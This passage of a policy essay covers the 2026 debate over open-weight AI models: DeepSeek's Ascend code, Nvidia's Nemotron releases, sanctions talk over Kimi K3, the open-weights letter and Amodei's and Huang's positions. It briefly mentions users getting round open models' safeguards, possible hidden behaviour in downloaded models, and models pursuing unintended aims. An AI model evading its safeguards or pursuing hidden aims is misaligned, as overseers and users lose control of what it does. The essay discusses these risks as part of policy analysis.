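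Huang was arguing at the time that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips in China. The warning supports that case because Chinese laboratories have less reason to write software for Huawei's chips if they can buy Nvidia's. He also suggested that American export controls may have sped up China's chip industry.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It said the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The typical wait for a reply's first token was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to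 TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*.

Those are good speeds, but DeepSeek chose the two hours, and most of the input came from a cache, so the system could reuse results from text it had already processed. The figures are also for running a finished model, which is easier than training one. They don't show how many of these chips Huawei can make.

The outcome Huang feared has not yet happened, because the same published code also supports Blackwell, Nvidia's recent generation of chips. DeepSeek had released the underlying software in October with support for both companies' hardware, so it seems to want the option of using either. But it is now much harder to defend what Huang told an American audience in 2025, that every download of a Chinese model helped make American technology the world's standard. Anyone with Huawei's Ascend chips can use DeepSeek's code for free, so if free software increases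 hardware sales, it can increase Huawei's too. That same week, TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas.

### Nemotron

Nvidia also tries to create demand by giving models away. Its Nemotron models are mostly meant for companies building agents. Nvidia publishes more about them than most developers do about theirs, releasing datasets and "recipes" for training and adapting the models as well as the weights. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, says organisations can customise them with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Nvidia uses OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation maintains, for both Nemotron 3 Ultra and the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The licence lets companies modify and use the models without paying Nvidia or asking permission.

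Nemotron is not fully open-source. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls it the prime example of a model between open-weight and open-source, because Nvidia releases a good amount of the training data but not all of it. Outsiders can still inspect far more of Nemotron than of Kimi K3.

Huang's remarks on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2026 help explain why a chipmaker would release free models. In a passage quoted in *From Jensen Huang*, he said that developers choose a computing platform because many people already use it, and he called this installed base the single most important part of a chip architecture. He also spoke of putting a supercomputer in the hands of every researcher and student, expecting that "eventually something amazing will happen". The same reasoning applies to free models. A student who learns on Nemotron will probably learn on Nvidia's software as well, and may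 later choose Nvidia's chips for an employer.

Nvidia introduced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, in three sizes named Nano, Super and Ultra. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI developers who share expertise, data and computing power. The group's first project was a base model that Nvidia and the French company Mistral would build together, for use in later Nemotron models. By then, according to Briski, people had downloaded Nemotron models from Hugging Face more than 45 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a team may download a model many times or never run it.

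Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest model, followed in June. It has 550 billion parameters, or weights, and scored 47.7 on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K2.6, an open model already released by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9. Moonshot released the much stronger Kimi K3 a month after Ultra's release.

Nvidia has since concentrated on smaller models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August, runs on a single graphics processor, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes relatively little computation to run. One version on NVIDIA's page for the model stores the weights in NVFP4, a four-bit format that Nvidia developed for its own chips. At four bits each, 30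 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes. In October, NVIDIA (2026) added Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which works with both images and text, for agents that handle documents and charts.

On 3 December 2026, Nemotron trailed the best open-weight models from both China and the United States. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model with 323, and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 had 368, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Lambert thinks the Nemotron project has the right ambition and strong people but has not yet succeeded. He also quotes Dylan Patel, head of the research company SemiAnalysis, who says the obstacle is talent more than money, because most of the best researchers work at a few large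 laboratories.

When Huang resigned in November, Lambert predicted that Nvidia's generous funding for open models would very likely end. Huang returned within two weeks, and on 1 December Nvidia announced a new generation of Nemotron models, starting with Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. It also announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model that makes quick choices for agents, and said that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition.

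Nvidia promises that Nemotron 4 Super will generate tokens five times faster, with the highest efficiency in its class, and that Nemotron 3.5 Decision will reduce the computing that agents need. Because Nvidia sells computing, it presumably expects lower costs to increase use by more than enough to offset the computing saved. Huang told investors to expect the same effect from DeepSeek and Kimi.

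## The dispute over restricting open weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not release its weights for download until 27 July. In between, officials in Washington argued about what to do about the model.

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was checking Chinese models for stolen American technology and might respond with sanctions. He cited "watermarks" of American models inside the Chinese ones, Axios reported. The next day he threatened sanctions over what he called "industrial-scale distillation attacks". The same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, accused Moonshot of building Kimi by distilling technology from Anthropic, one of Nvidia's most important customers. Kratsios added that Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to do it, according to Axios (2026).

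Training a model on a rival's answers takes much less computing power than teaching it the same skills from scratch. A watermark here would be a pattern in the American model's writing that the copy has picked up. Finding one would be good evidence that a Chinese model had learned from that writing, but weaker evidence of theft, because the public web contains so much AI-written text that a laboratory can collect some by accident.

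### Four policies under one name

Restricting open models can mean barring models from a particular country, punishing developers who copy, requiring tests of the most capable models, or forbidding anyone to publish weights. An official can favour one and reject the rest.

Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had also considered a milder version, in which those companies would have to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for a breach. A large bank might accept such terms, but a small university probably could not, because nobody can certify that a model of Kimi's size contains no hidden behaviour. For many users, the conditions would therefore amount to a ban. Huang responded that American companies should be free to use Chinese models and can contain the ones they download.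 A rule based on origin would be easy to get round. If an American start-up had trained Llama on R1's answers, as DeepSeek did, its model would have had R1's political bias and still counted as American.

Bessent's sanctions were meant to punish copying. Huang regards distillation as ordinary learning, but he told Axios that companies should face consequences if they break contracts or violate privacy. By that reasoning, Anthropic could sue Moonshot for any breach of its terms while Americans kept using Kimi. But Anthropic would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Beijing, which is the best argument for involving the Treasury. Sanctions could cut Moonshot off from American customers, though they could not retrieve copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. They also have little to do with openness, since a laboratory can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed.

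A testing requirement would treat models according to what they can do, regardless of who made them. At the end of July the Commerce Department was finishing a framework for reviewing the safety of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic wants such tests to be compulsory. In July Huang also favoured testing, but not as a condition of release. A licensing requirement would go further, because a regulator could refuse to grant a licence.

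Few people, if any, in the July debate seem to have asked for a general ban on publishing weights, which is what Huang's allies argue hardest against. Bessent wanted to act against companies that copy models, the White House was considering rules for Chinese models, and Anthropic says it has never wanted a ban. An American ban would also stop Nvidia and OpenAI from publishing weights but not Moonshot, the most obvious target, because it is in Beijing.

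### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter Huang shared in his first post on X, initially had 25 signatories. They included Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Palantir; developers of open models such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection; the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; and Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face. CrowdStrike also signed. Its researchers had found the flaws in R1's code, but they could test the raw model only because DeepSeek had published it.

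The signatories argue that the United States faces a choice over AI similar to the one in the 1980s, when the pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would improve only if companies kept tight control of their code. They point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that the American military relies on it. The comparison fits their economic argument, because in both cases a start-up can build on work that it could never have paid for. It is less helpful on policy, because the pioneers were challenging companies that preferred to keep their code private, whereas the signatories want to prevent restrictions by a government worried about what strangers might do with the models.

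The signatories are more careful about security than Huang was in his post. They write only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and security. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models. They add that people can also break into or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

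The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only after somebody has suffered it, the protections will come too late, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If a laboratory test is enough, the signatories are asking for something close to what Anthropic wants.

The signatories defend distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial remedies for them. They do not explain which efforts are unlawful, which is the point in dispute over Kimi. They ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". The word "premature" leaves room for later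 restrictions, but the signatories do not indicate when they would accept them.

*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) noted that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot. An official could agree with nearly everything they wrote, promote American open models, and still keep Kimi out of American offices. Huang had gone further in his interview three days earlier. The signatories' omission is understandable, because openness was hard to present as American that month. On 17 July, Xi Jinping had claimed it for China at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

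Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after the letter came out. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, SpaceX and two of Nvidia's competitors, AMD and Intel. OpenAI sells mostly closed models and had accused Chinese rivals of siphoning capabilities from its models, so its signature suggests that the letter requires little of its signatories. TechRadar found the letter vague enough to read in several ways.

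Nvidia followed it on 27 July with a second statement, backed by dozens of companies including Microsoft, Palantir and Salesforce. They warned that "blanket restrictions" on open frontier models would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. The next day Huang met the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff in Washington and told reporters that "we need open weight for safety". Warner, who serves on the intelligence committee, found Huang's argument compelling and said, "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle". Warner doubted that the government could still restrict open models, while Huang thinks it should not try.

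### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the signatories on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear applies whether or not the models are open. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

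He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these respects because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using such models would achieve nothing, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would only protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

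Amodei wants the United States to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese laboratories partly make up for their shortage of chips and come within a few months of the American frontier. Finally, he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be worldwide to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has an interest in preventing them too.

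He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase some kinds of competition and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, though the signatories had not put either claim quite so strongly. His example from biology is still a good one. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, showed. He would use tests to decide whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

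Applying the same test to every model would affect open developers more, because only a closed developer can respond to a bad result with filters and monitoring. Amodei does not explain what should happen to an open model that fails. If it has to stay unpublished, mandatory testing would in practice ban the most capable open models, at least until somebody finds safeguards that users cannot remove. That may be the right policy, but his critics have some reason to think his position is harder on open models than it sounds.

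A month earlier, in June, Anthropic had itself opposed a restriction, when the American government placed export controls on its models. According to The Next Web, this was the first such measure aimed at particular AI models rather than chips. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, and that the precedent could halt new releases by every frontier developer. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The Next Web compared this with the July letter because in both cases the objection was that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. Like Huang's argument for opening up Mythos, this objection holds only if equally capable models exist elsewhere.

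### Limits on the strongest models

Limits can be defended without relying on Anthropic, which competes with open models. CAISI also found that users can get round an open model's safeguards. If officials delay a harmless model, researchers and companies lose a few months, but officials cannot reverse a decision to allow one that can help somebody start an epidemic. A delay could therefore be worthwhile even for a model that would probably do no such harm.

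Huang and his allies reply that delaying releases also does harm, because defenders and researchers would have to wait for the models. Somebody would also have to decide which models are too capable to publish, and the companies that already sell closed models of that strength would gain most from a strict limit. Outside researchers could study the best models only with a developer's permission. If only the United States imposed limits, American researchers would face these disadvantages while people elsewhere downloaded Moonshot's next models.

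The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a middle position. It thinks regulation should depend on a model's capability and risk and on enforceable controls, not on openness alone. It adds that institutions must adapt to powerful AI being widely available.

This seems about right, and it implies that the case for a limit depends on what people can already download. Delaying a model that merely matches existing ones would protect hardly anybody because it adds little danger, but a model far ahead of them, particularly in biology, could add much more. Z.ai and Moonshot already hold back somewhat by choice. A compulsory delay for the few strongest models would keep most of the benefits of openness, although defenders might need much longer than the two weeks Z.ai gave them with GLM-5.3.

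### Huang's testimony in December

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October despite Bessent's threats. Huang's position in Washington had weakened. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren had complained that he would not spend even an hour answering Congress's questions in public. He did answer them publicly in December, and the senators mainly wanted to know how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

Huang first spoke in private, on 1 December, to leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House China Committee, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026). He reportedly said that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI and its safety, and that established companies can use them to reinvent themselves. The conditions he set there were evaluation, safeguards and respect for the law, and they applied to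 both open and closed models. If EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026) gives the order correctly, he now wants evaluation to come before use. In July he had wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone and fix problems as they appeared.

The Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December was about export controls, according to its title in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang gave the senators three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and that open models are important to "America’s freedom to innovate" and "can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety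 and security". He added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

This position is narrower than the one he took in July, when he said the country needed open weights for safety. In December he said only that they can help researchers improve safety, which is much easier to defend. His written statement did not mention Kimi or DeepSeek, or repeat that American companies should be free to use Chinese models. But it is hard to tell how much he has changed his mind, because a chief executive answering questions about smuggled chips has good reason to sound cooperative, and any company has to comply with the law. He has not withdrawn what he said in July, and he did not endorse a particular restriction in his statement.

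Huang and Amodei now hold fairly similar views on open weights. Neither has called for a ban on open models, both would act against copying that breaks the law or a contract, and both want powerful models to be evaluated. Amodei wants the evaluation to be mandatory. In the published accounts of his House statement, Huang did not specify who would carry it out or whether a developer could release a model that failed.

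Amodei and Huang disagree much more about chips. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China because he believes Chinese laboratories cannot overtake American ones without them. Huang wants the right to sell China the most advanced chips, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*, and argues that America should run faster instead of closing itself off. He holds that the United States should have the best chips first, and more of them, which would still allow Nvidia to sell some to China.
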